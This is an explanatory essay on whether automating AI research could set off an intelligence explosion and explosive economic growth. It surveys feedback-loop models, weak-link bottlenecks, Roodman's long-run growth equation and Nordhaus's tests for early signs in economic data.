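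If hardware can grow, there are more feedback loops, because AI could help design better chips and the income from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, about 65% for the loop through better chip technology, and about 80% for the loop through producing more chips. These figures rest only on qualitative arguments, but they suggest that assuming fixed hardware understates the chance that progress ever accelerates. The assumption is more realistic for the first year or two, because new chip factories take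 years to build.

### How acceleration can fade

If elasticities are constant, as assumed so far, acceleration never stops once it starts. In practice they will probably change, and a bottleneck is enough to change them. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project, measured by time, and the remaining 10% can't go any faster. At first, making AI 1% faster speeds up the whole project by about 0.9%. Once AI is nine times as fast as it was at the start, its share of the work takes only as long as the rest, and making it another 1% faster speeds up the project by only about 0.5%.

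With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress accelerates only while this figure is above 0.83. It starts at 0.9, so progress accelerates at first. But the figure falls below 0.83 once AI works 1.8 times as fast, so in this example the acceleration ends when the project as a whole runs only 1.67 times as fast.

The example assumes that AI never learns to do the remaining 10%. Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Jones of the 1995 law, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share of tasks can grow, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The tasks AI can't do today are therefore weak evidence against an explosion unless AI is learning to do them slowly.

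Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that runs out a "growth spurt." One could occur if AI improves some algorithms and not others. If two steps in training use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Growth could also run out if an algorithm has little room for improvement. For example, if the code that performs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the best possible speed, it can only become twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

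They expect AI to improve fastest at work that takes few resources to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Testing whether a new model design is better takes far more. If they are right, the first large speed-ups could come from work with relatively little room for improvement, and we could infer little from an early acceleration about how long it would last.

Some algorithms also need a lot of hardware to be useful. Hans Gundlach and his coauthors found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against an assumption forecasters often make, that AI capability depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T), the amount of computation used to train a system. They offer an extreme alternative in which capability equals T × min(A, T). If T stays at 100, raising A from 10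 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until there is more hardware.

The same evidence has a less pessimistic interpretation. AI companies had more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with fixed hardware might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from past data how well that would work, because the leading companies have never had to do it.

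Experiments also need hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited growth in computing power and data among the possible constraints on software progress. If a company has a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher has a hundredth as many chips as before. The extra researchers can still help by choosing better experiments or finding ones that need less computing power, but the returns to adding more of them will fall. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could still be strong enough to cause one. They identify possible ways around two bottlenecks, the computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. A possible workaround may fail when a laboratory tries it, so their argument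 shows only that these bottlenecks might not be decisive.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data, while Ho and his coauthors argue that most of it helps AI get more out of the data it has. If Millidge is right, further progress depends largely on where the next improvements in data come from. Filtering training text seems to give a one-time gain. Building tasks for AI to practise on is easier to automate, and AI could help.

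### A reproduction number that changes

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts several of these effects into a single quantity. He calls it a reproduction number, and it has the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the gain were lost. χ is the fraction of the gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. As with k, the threshold is 1, which here determines whether the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next.

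Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so in Jones's law with AI researchers, χa equals λ, σ equals β, and R equals r. Unlike r, R can change as AI improves. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75 because half of each gain is lost in development. As companies get better at using what AI produces, R rises to about 1.06. Each line of research also has a limit, and σ increases as AI approaches it, so R soon falls below 1 again. A new scientific idea could move the limit outward and start another acceleration.

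In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or human researchers speed up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress doesn't show whether self-sustaining acceleration is under way. A system with R slightly above 1 could look ordinary at first. The length of the development cycle limits how fast an improvement can multiply. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes half a year, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 44% a year, however much research takes place in each cycle.

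Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback while keeping everything else the same. Without feedback, AI reaches broad human-level competence after 24 years and superintelligence after 96.

| Strength of feedback | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 96 years | 72 years |
| R always below 1 | 21 years | 74 years | 53 years |
| R briefly above 1 | 13 years | 25 years | 12 years |
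| Strong | 8.4 years | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| Very strong | 4.5 years | 5.0 years | 5 months |

These dates are only illustrative. Burtsev chose the baseline to roughly match expert surveys, had no direct estimates of a or σ, and placed the two milestones arbitrarily. The pattern is more informative. Even feedback that never sustains itself brings superintelligence 22 years closer. The interval between the milestones varies by a factor of 160, while the date of the first varies by a factor of about five. If anything like this holds in reality, people who roughly agree about when AI will match human beings could still disagree enormously about the following decade.

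A group of laboratories can also be above the threshold when each one is below it individually. Burtsev compares laboratories that mostly keep their discoveries to themselves with laboratories that learn a lot from one another. In the second group, every laboratory has an R below 1 and puts in 20% less effort, yet the group gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the secretive laboratories. These numbers are also illustrative, but they suggest that measuring feedback with data from inside one company could understate its strength across the industry.

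Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth would ever become infinite, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against, but either could change. He recommends also tracking whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how short each round of improvement could become. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds currently take, especially for training new models.

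## From faster AI research to economic output

An intelligence explosion would make AI far more capable, but GDP would rise only as far as people and firms could turn that capability into goods and services. Another elasticity measures the strength of this step: the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1%. Suppose it is between 0.05 and 0.3. Output would then be between 12% higher and twice as high if capability grew tenfold, and between 41% higher and eight times as high if capability grew a thousandfold. So the more AI improves, the more a forecast of GDP depends on how the rest of the economy responds.

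Nobody has measured this elasticity well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These answers are good evidence that AI's capabilities have so far been well ahead of its effect on output, but much weaker evidence about the effect of systems that could do whole jobs unaided.

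### Narrow and broad capabilities

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities contribute to AI research, so research could accelerate without making the broad capabilities that raise output improve more quickly. This is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a shortage of suitable data might limit AI in practical work.

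Broad capabilities accelerate only if algorithmic gains keep passing through to them. Suppose the feedback in AI research has a total strength of 1.1, so algorithmic progress accelerates, but each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.2% less responsive to further gains. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, 1.1 − 0.2 would have to exceed 1, but it is only 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, algorithmic progress gets about 7% faster, while the growth of broad capabilities gets about 7% slower.

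Programming and mathematics share some skills with other work, so some of AI's gains in them might carry over. But a forecaster still has to multiply the probability of a software intelligence explosion by the probability that its gains would be broad if one happened. Someone who puts these at 40% and 50% should give only a 20% chance to an economic acceleration that happens this way.

### Acemoglu's calculation

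Acemoglu's low estimate comes from multiplying four numbers. If part of an economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, total factor productivity rises by that part's share of GDP times the cost saving. He starts from a rating of occupational tasks by Tyna Eloundou and her coauthors, which implies that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of the American economy. A study of computer vision suggests that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years. Two experiments, one with professional writers and one with customer-service agents, give an average saving in labour costs of 27%. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks. So the gain is

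0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

He then lowers the estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

The 23% figure matters most and has the weakest support, since it comes from a different technology and depends on costs that are falling. But better estimates alone can't turn this calculation into a forecast of explosive growth. If firms automated all of the tasks in the 19.9% and paid nothing for labour in them, the formula would give a gain of 10.6%, or about 1% a year for a decade. The formula covers a single round of cost savings. AI that takes on new kinds of task or makes discoveries would change the inputs, and Acemoglu assumes this won't happen in the coming decade.

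### Weak links

For larger changes, the tasks that AI can't do become the main constraint. Charles Jones, the author of the 1995 law, calls them "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Suppose people keep a share f of all tasks, and AI multiplies output in the others by z. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, total output is multiplied by

1 / (f + (1 − f)/z).

If software makes up 2% of the economy and AI supplies it in unlimited quantities, f is 0.98 and total output rises by only about 2%. The table gives the multiple of today's output when AI automates larger shares of the economy.

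| Tasks left to people | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | AI without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 25% | 3.1x | 3.9x | 4x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| None | 10x | 100x | No limit |

When people keep half the tasks, output has almost nothing left to gain once AI is ten times as productive in the other half. The price of AI's work also falls as it becomes abundant. When people keep 10% of tasks and AI is 100 times as productive in the rest, the share of all spending that goes to AI's tasks falls from 90% to about 8%. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The same thing happened in farming, which takes a much smaller share of spending than it did before machines made food cheap.

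The table assumes that nobody changes jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider what happens if all the workers whom AI replaces move into the remaining tasks. Writing σ for the elasticity of substitution (not Burtsev's σ), and assuming unlimited AI output in automated tasks, the multiple becomes

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With 10% of tasks left unautomated and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold rather than tenfold if displaced workers can move to those tasks. Workers' ability to change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing, could therefore matter as much as how good AI gets at their old jobs.

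The result is extremely sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. With 10% of tasks left, the formula gives a 66-fold rise in output at the low end and a 49-million-fold rise at the high end. The higher figure is absurd as a forecast, because AI output will never be unlimited and substitution between capital and labour is only a rough guide to substitution between tasks. But the comparison shows that an economist could know exactly which tasks AI will automate and still be unable to predict how much economic output would rise.

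### How fast the weak links disappear

A large rise in output produces explosive growth only if it happens quickly. A hundredfold rise over ten years is growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it is less than 10% a year.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) how automation can continue indefinitely while growth stays ordinary. In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The formula for displaced workers gives the same result. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output grows by about 2% a year forever, even after machines have taken over 99% of the tasks people do now. This could explain why growth in rich countries hasn't kept accelerating despite two centuries of automation.

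If machines instead take over 1% of the *original* tasks each year, growth starts at 2% and reaches about 4% once half the tasks are automated. It rises to 23% when people have only 10% of the tasks left and 56% when they have 5%. The last tasks are the most valuable to automate because each one limits how much the economy gains from automating the others. Growth can also be fast under the first pattern. If machines take over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 23% a year from the beginning.

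Growth is certain to diverge only when people have no essential tasks left. Aghion and his coauthors also found that fully automating research can lead to a singularity if diminishing returns are not too strong, but that human involvement in some stages of research may be enough to limit growth.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate the size of these effects in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They find that the productivity of machines has historically grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour and general productivity combined. The gains from automation have therefore come mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster. In their simulation of the future, where automation affects both goods and research, growth accelerates over the next 75 years. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration,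 and only 19% higher in 2060, so annual growth between those dates is roughly two-thirds of a percentage point higher.

The simulation result seriously challenges the expectation that growth will explode soon after AI research accelerates, but it depends on automation behaving roughly as it did in the past. Each earlier machine did a few kinds of work, and people had to invent new machines to automate other work. An AI that could learn most jobs would remove weak links much faster, and the history used in the simulation includes no such technology.

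### An economy that can build its own workers

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can do people's jobs. The reason they consider least robust is the single large gain from automating many tasks at once. The other two depend on firms being able to build more AI workers, which they can't do with people.

Their main argument is about returns to scale. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when everything that investment can expand grows by 1%, with technology unchanged. Let r now measure the returns to research for technology in the whole economy and not just for AI algorithms. Growth accelerates if

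d + r > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of about 0.32 for the United States from work by Nick Bloom and his coauthors. When human labour is fixed, investment expands only capital such as machines and buildings, so d is roughly capital's share of output, about 0.35. The sum is 0.67, which is too low for growth to accelerate by itself. When AI can replace workers, investment can expand labour too. A second factory with identical machines and AI staff should produce as much as the first, which makes d about 1 and the sum 1.32. Doubling all inputs then multiplies output by 2.5, and the extra output pays for the next doubling sooner.

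This threshold is much easier to meet than the one for software alone, where r has to exceed 1. AI could therefore set off explosive economic growth even if a software intelligence explosion died out, but it would need to do nearly all physical work as well as office work. If scarce land or minerals kept d below 0.68, growth would still fade.

Their other argument needs no technological progress at all. If AI labour has the 70% share of output that they assign to labour, and firms keep investing in more of it, output can grow by more than 30% a year as long as an AI worker costs less than

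$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. From a common estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they put the cost of an equivalent AI at about $15,000, which requires a saving rate of 20%. Many countries have saved that much. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is near the high end of the estimates, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Robots are another problem. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%.

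The cost of computation should fall. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that hardware prices halve every two and a half years, which would make the same computation 16 times cheaper after a decade. In a 2001 model by Hanson, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, the rate at which computing improves. But more workers don't automatically make each person richer. If a country's population and output both double, average income stays the same. For AI workers to produce explosive growth in living standards, people would have to want far more of the things those workers can make.

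### Feedback through the economy

Davidson, Halperin and their coauthors use a network to combine the software loop with the loops that run through hardware and the economy. They list everything that accumulates, such as algorithms and several kinds of hardware, and make a grid showing how much a 1% rise in each speeds up the accumulation of itself and the others. The grid's largest *eigenvalue* measures how strongly the whole system amplifies a gain, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. In the earlier example, a 1% rise in either of two kinds of AI efficiency speeds up its own progress by 0.8% and the other's by 0.3%, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

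Cunningham and colleagues apply this test to AI with hardware that accumulates in proportion to output. Take the earlier case in which r for AI software is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so software feedback fades by itself. Suppose that 1% more computing power for training raises AI capability by 1%, and 1% more for experiments and AI researchers speeds up discovery by 0.2%. If a is the elasticity of output with respect to AI capability, progress accelerates when

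0.8 + a + 0.4a > 1,

or when a is above about 0.14. The a comes from spending on training, and the 0.4a from spending on research, whose effect β amplifies. A modest response from the economy can thus turn a fading process into an accelerating one.

Weak links can then end the acceleration. Suppose people keep 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the table. At first, a 1% gain in AI's productivity raises output by 0.9%, far more than the 0.14% needed to sustain the acceleration. The effect falls below 0.14% once AI is about 54 times as productive as at the start, and to 0.08% at 100 times. The acceleration therefore ends at about 54 times unless AI has taken over more tasks by then. So the weak-link and feedback-loop arguments differ less in the mechanism than in how quickly AI is assumed to learn new kinds of work.

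Epoch AI's GATE model contains a version of the economic loop. Investment buys computing power, more computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another in GATE too, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit output, but only temporarily, because AI can eventually do all of them.

The economic loop is slower than the software loop, but it might start well before GDP responds. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the same equations can describe a single AI company, whose growing revenue lets it buy more chips. Outside investors currently fund most of the leading companies' spending, so they can keep the loop running before the economic results they expect arrive. The loop could also stop before then if investors lose confidence.

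### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and rate each as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. Four of the objections rated "unlikely" deserve the most attention.

Governments might restrict AI. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled both out until Parliament repealed the bans. This is some evidence that a lasting worldwide ban on a very profitable technology is unlikely. Regulation can still slow growth without stopping AI from spreading. If courts and hospitals had to keep a person in charge of every decision, the law would create weak links that technical progress could not remove.

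Shortages of land, energy or physical capital might limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If land allowed output to grow a hundredfold, an economy could grow by 30% a year for almost 18 years before land ran short. Capital might be a tighter constraint in the early years. China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and grew by around 15% in its best years, so explosive growth of 30% a year would require building at roughly twice China's fastest pace.

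Automation might take a long time because some tasks, especially physical ones, need far more computing power or data than others. Most detailed studies of AI progress suggest a gap of at most 10 orders of magnitude in training computation between the first noticeable economic effects and full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think crossing this gap would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. A hundredfold increase in output over 35 years would mean average growth of 14% a year, which is below their threshold for explosive growth but faster than any large economy has grown for that long.

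Finally, AI systems might be too unreliable or too hard to control for firms to deploy widely. If people therefore had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks, and σ were a third, output would rise only eightfold. For growth to average 30%, that rise would have to happen in less than eight years. This objection seems the hardest of the four to dismiss, because an AI could be very good at research, where people can test its results, and still be unsafe to leave in charge of a power grid.

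If each of these four obstacles had a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, independently of the others, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are correlated. If large numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several obstacles at once, and if they aren't, several obstacles will probably hold. Correlation makes it less likely that something blocks explosive growth, but it also makes the extremes more likely. They conclude that if AI can do almost all jobs, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

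They reason carefully about each obstacle, but their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They also warn against high confidence in either direction, because the growth models have never been tested under conditions like these.

### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulates how much the economy would gain from AI that can replace people. In his "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive. In his "Agent World", AI systems also do jobs and research on their own, and firms can make more of them by buying computing power. He simulates each world 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions each time.

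| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

In Sytsma's headline result, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average. The median gap is 2.6 points. Both figures compare two hypothetical futures with AI, and neither is a forecast of what AI will add to growth. Sytsma intends Agent World as an upper bound on the benefits of autonomous AI. An AI agent there can substitute perfectly for a human worker, so the weak links that dominate Jones and Tonetti's simulation can't arise in production. He also assumes that developers have solved safety and control, and that the transition causes no political backlash.

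By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but the gap in a typical simulation is much smaller. An economy growing 5.8% a year would end up only 2.1 times as large as one growing 2.0%, and the median growth rates imply a ratio of about 1.7. The average is pulled up by a few simulations with extremely fast growth, in some of which Agent World's economy is several orders of magnitude larger. In 2% of the simulations, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because AI agents are inefficient and there isn't enough computing power to run many of them.

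Much of this spread comes from assumptions with hardly any evidence behind them. The most important is the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support, which Sytsma varies by a factor of 1,000. The share of GDP spent on computing hardware, which he varies from 0.3% to 10%, also has a large effect. He does not model electricity limits separately, although he cites an estimate that data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times as much as in 2022.

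The gains also depend heavily on how much of the research AI takes over. When AI agents make up more than 90% of researchers, Agent World's growth rate by 2045 is at least 15 percentage points higher than Tool World's, but when they make up between 10% and 50%, the advantage is small. Partial automation of research might therefore look disappointing for years, and forecasters could infer little from it about full automation.

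A very small change in the difficulty of research also has a large effect. Sytsma starts with a value of 0.45 for the exponent that describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, and lets it drift by up to 0.03 in either direction as AI replaces human researchers. A shift of 0.01 changes the growth gap by almost one percentage point a year near the middle of that range, and by up to three towards the ends. He classifies this parameter as pure speculation because no economy has had a research workforce made up mostly of machines.

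## The long record of economic growth

For most of history, an economy that produced more food soon had more workers. More workers came up with more ideas, which raised output further. Some economists think this loop explains why world output has grown faster and faster over thousands of years. AI could restart it, because an economy that can build AI workers can again turn higher output into more workers.

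Even rough figures show that economic growth has accelerated. Roodman (2020) estimates in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. It is much less clear whether growth sped up steadily or in a few jumps, and whether it is still speeding up.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer modeled the loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) using two assumptions. He assumes that any number of people can use an idea at once, so technology improves faster when there are more people to think of ideas. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that technology limits population. When output rises, the population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. Together, these assumptions imply that a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage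 terms, and Kremer found that the record fits this prediction over most of history.

He also compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. According to Davidson, their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Two random rankings of five regions would match exactly 1 time in 120. But there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more kinds of land, plants and animals, so population may not explain the match.

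The population record is less regular than the model. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses Kremer's figures, in which world population doubled from 50 million to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BCE, but took a thousand years to grow from 190 million in 200 CE to 360 million in 1200. The data include only two figures for the 15,000 years before 10,000 BCE.

Estimates of ancient output are even weaker. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) assumes an income of $400 per person for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose in step with population. He uses uncertainty ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700. Historians' population estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because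 many historians copied or adjusted earlier figures.

Davidson acknowledges that the data are so poor that growth might not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500. Most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a single transition around the industrial revolution. If that is right, the record contains one large jump and is harder to extrapolate.

In 2000, Hanson proposed that economic growth sped up in a sequence of jumps. As Roodman describes Hanson's model, output over two million years is a sum of several exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. The faster ones started so small that they took much longer to become noticeable, and they match the rise of toolmaking, farming and industry.

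Roodman's figures imply, roughly, that output doubled every 200,000 years between one million and 10,000 BCE, every 1,300 years from then until 1820, and every 30 years since. So growth became about 150 times faster after 10,000 BCE and a further 45 times faster after 1820. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time from its recent 19 years to between six weeks and five months. Hanson projected an even shorter doubling time, measured in days.

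Two transitions are very little evidence for when a third might come. If they arrive at random, about twice every 12,000 years, the chance of another in the next 75 years is roughly 1%. But each era might instead last for a similar number of doublings of output. Output doubled five times between one million and 10,000 BCE, about nine times between then and 1820, and between six and seven times since. On that assumption, the next transition could come at any time in the next few decades, but the record doesn't show which assumption is right.

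### A growth equation with random shocks

Roodman, who was then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a model in which history could have gone differently. He borrowed mathematics from the pricing of stock options, where random shocks continually disturb a trend. Informally, if Y is world output, his equation is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock.

The constant s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive that investment is, and δ is mostly the rate at which productive capacity decays. The exponent B determines whether growth accelerates. If B were 0, growth would fluctuate around a constant rate. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%. Because Y is on both sides of the equation, a shock has lasting effects. For example, a plague that reduces output also reduces later growth.

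Roodman fitted the equation to output since 10,000 BCE and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In his illustrations, one simulated economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others haven't exploded by the year 5000. Chance alone can therefore shift the date of an explosion by thousands of years.

Simulations that start from the actual output of 2019 have a much narrower range. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. That range describes how precisely Roodman can estimate the median, not the range of possible dates. Davidson used the same model to predict the first year of growth above 30%, and got a median of 2043 and an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. The range is lopsided because bad luck can delay an explosion by more than good luck can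 bring it forward.

The table shows how the median date changes when Roodman uses different data.

| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures scaled down | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures scaled up | 2043 |
| Output since one million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since one million BCE, by year after 1950 | 2060 |
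| Preferred version, but with data only to 2000 | 2031 |
| Data only to 2000, with another economist's output estimates | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures matter surprisingly little, at least if they all go in the same direction. The recent data matter more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 made the median date of the predicted explosion 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the period added. The 2022 date has already passed. When Roodman fitted the equation to population instead of output, the median date was 2175.

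Roodman also tested whether the model could predict each period from the data before it. It couldn't predict the industrial revolution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted range, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surprises. Since about 1960, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

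If the model were right, high and low readings would be mixed at random. Long runs of each suggest that the model omits something persistent. The simulations therefore understate the true uncertainty, since they include random shocks and imprecise estimates but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population by 2026 is another reason for caution, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

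Roodman's fitted model puts the chance that output never explodes, starting from 2019, at about 1 in 10^69, which is more confidence than anyone should have in an economic model. But when Roodman includes data back to one million BCE, the model gives early humans only about a 2% chance of ever taking off, and in almost all the simulations they dwindle away.

Roodman's case for a future collapse comes from a separate simulation with several inputs, including natural resources that replenish slowly and are used up by production. The extra resources bring the explosion forward by about a thousand years. The booming economy then exhausts them, and output falls to zero. He chose the rates of replenishment and depletion for illustration, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how likely a collapse is. It does show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting that it continues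 forever. Roodman thinks the projections are best read as a sign of instability. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion and thinks either a boom or a collapse is possible.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson's 2021 report compares the accelerating growth of world output with the steadier growth of output per person in the United States, which has been about 2% a year for 150 years. Extending the US trend gives ordinary growth until 2100. World output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and extending that acceleration gives 30% a year within a few decades. Davidson puts more weight on the US record for the near future, because it is recent and reliable, and increasing weight on the world record for distant dates.

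He thinks the demographic transition explains why the two records differ. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer. Higher output then raised incomes instead of population, which broke Kremer's loop. This would explain why Roodman's model, which assumes the loop still works, overpredicts growth in recent decades.

The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because research might also have become more difficult around the same time. Davidson considered this and concluded that growth would probably have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a more basic alternative, that institutions drive growth. If better laws and property rights caused most of the historical acceleration, a larger workforce of AI systems might not repeat it.

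Davidson argues that the long record supports explosive growth only if AI can replace human workers. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow, because population growth is falling and the number of researchers will probably rise more slowly. He considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible. A forecaster who follows him would therefore expect two clusters of outcomes, weighted by the probability of advanced AI.

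Roodman's model also starts from the wrong growth rate. Davidson notes that models like it imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, when the actual rate over the previous two decades was about 3.5%. He built a version that starts from the actual rate but keeps the historical tendency to accelerate. It delays explosive growth by about 40 years but still places it within this century.

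Davidson's main conclusion is that the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he puts the overall probability at about 30%. The 10% is only a minimum, so it is compatible with the 30%, but quoting it as his best estimate understates his view by a factor of three. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson's appendix gives it without that condition.

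One objection is that growth of 30% a year is far above any on record. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out the growth of 1900, which was ten times faster than in 1400. This is a good reason not to treat past growth rates as a ceiling. But someone who predicted a tenfold increase in growth every century would have been wrong nearly every time, so the record gives little support for an explosion in any particular century without a specific reason to expect one, which for Davidson is AI.

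### Early signs in economic data

If explosive growth were close, some part of the economy should already be growing very fast, as manufacturing did before the industrial revolution had much effect on total output. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in a 2021 paper. He used American data to devise seven tests of the hypothesis that rapid productivity growth in information technology would set off explosive growth.

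According to Davidson, the tests cover total factor productivity, real wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital, among other things. The reasoning is that if computers were becoming good enough to replace workers on a large scale, productivity growth should speed up, a larger share of income should go to the owners of machines, and capital should get cheaper and accumulate faster. Five of the seven tests showed no movement towards an explosion. The other two showed movement, but so slow that explosive growth would begin only around 2100. Nordhaus repeated three of the tests with data from the information technology sector alone, and the results were slightly more favourable to an explosion but still pointed to none for decades.

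Nordhaus's results are decent evidence against an explosion that was already under way, but his data run only to about 2014, before the current generation of AI, and cover industries much broader than AI. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows by 40% a year while everything else grows by 3%. In the first year, it adds about 0.04 percentage points to total growth, which is too little to notice. It would take 15 years to reach a tenth of the economy, and by then it would be adding about four points a year. Many small sectors grow quickly for a while and then stop, so early growth in AI revenue wouldn't be conclusive either. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 because of Nordhaus's results, but hardly changed his probability for the second half of the century.

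## Measured returns to AI research and simulations built on them

Nordhaus looked for signs of an explosion in data on whole industries. Other researchers have tried to measure r, the returns to research, in software itself. In principle this takes only two numbers. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, Jones's law implies that

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input,

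with both rates in logarithms. If a program becomes twice as efficient each year while the number of people working on it grows fourfold, each doubling of research brings half a doubling of efficiency, and r is 0.5.

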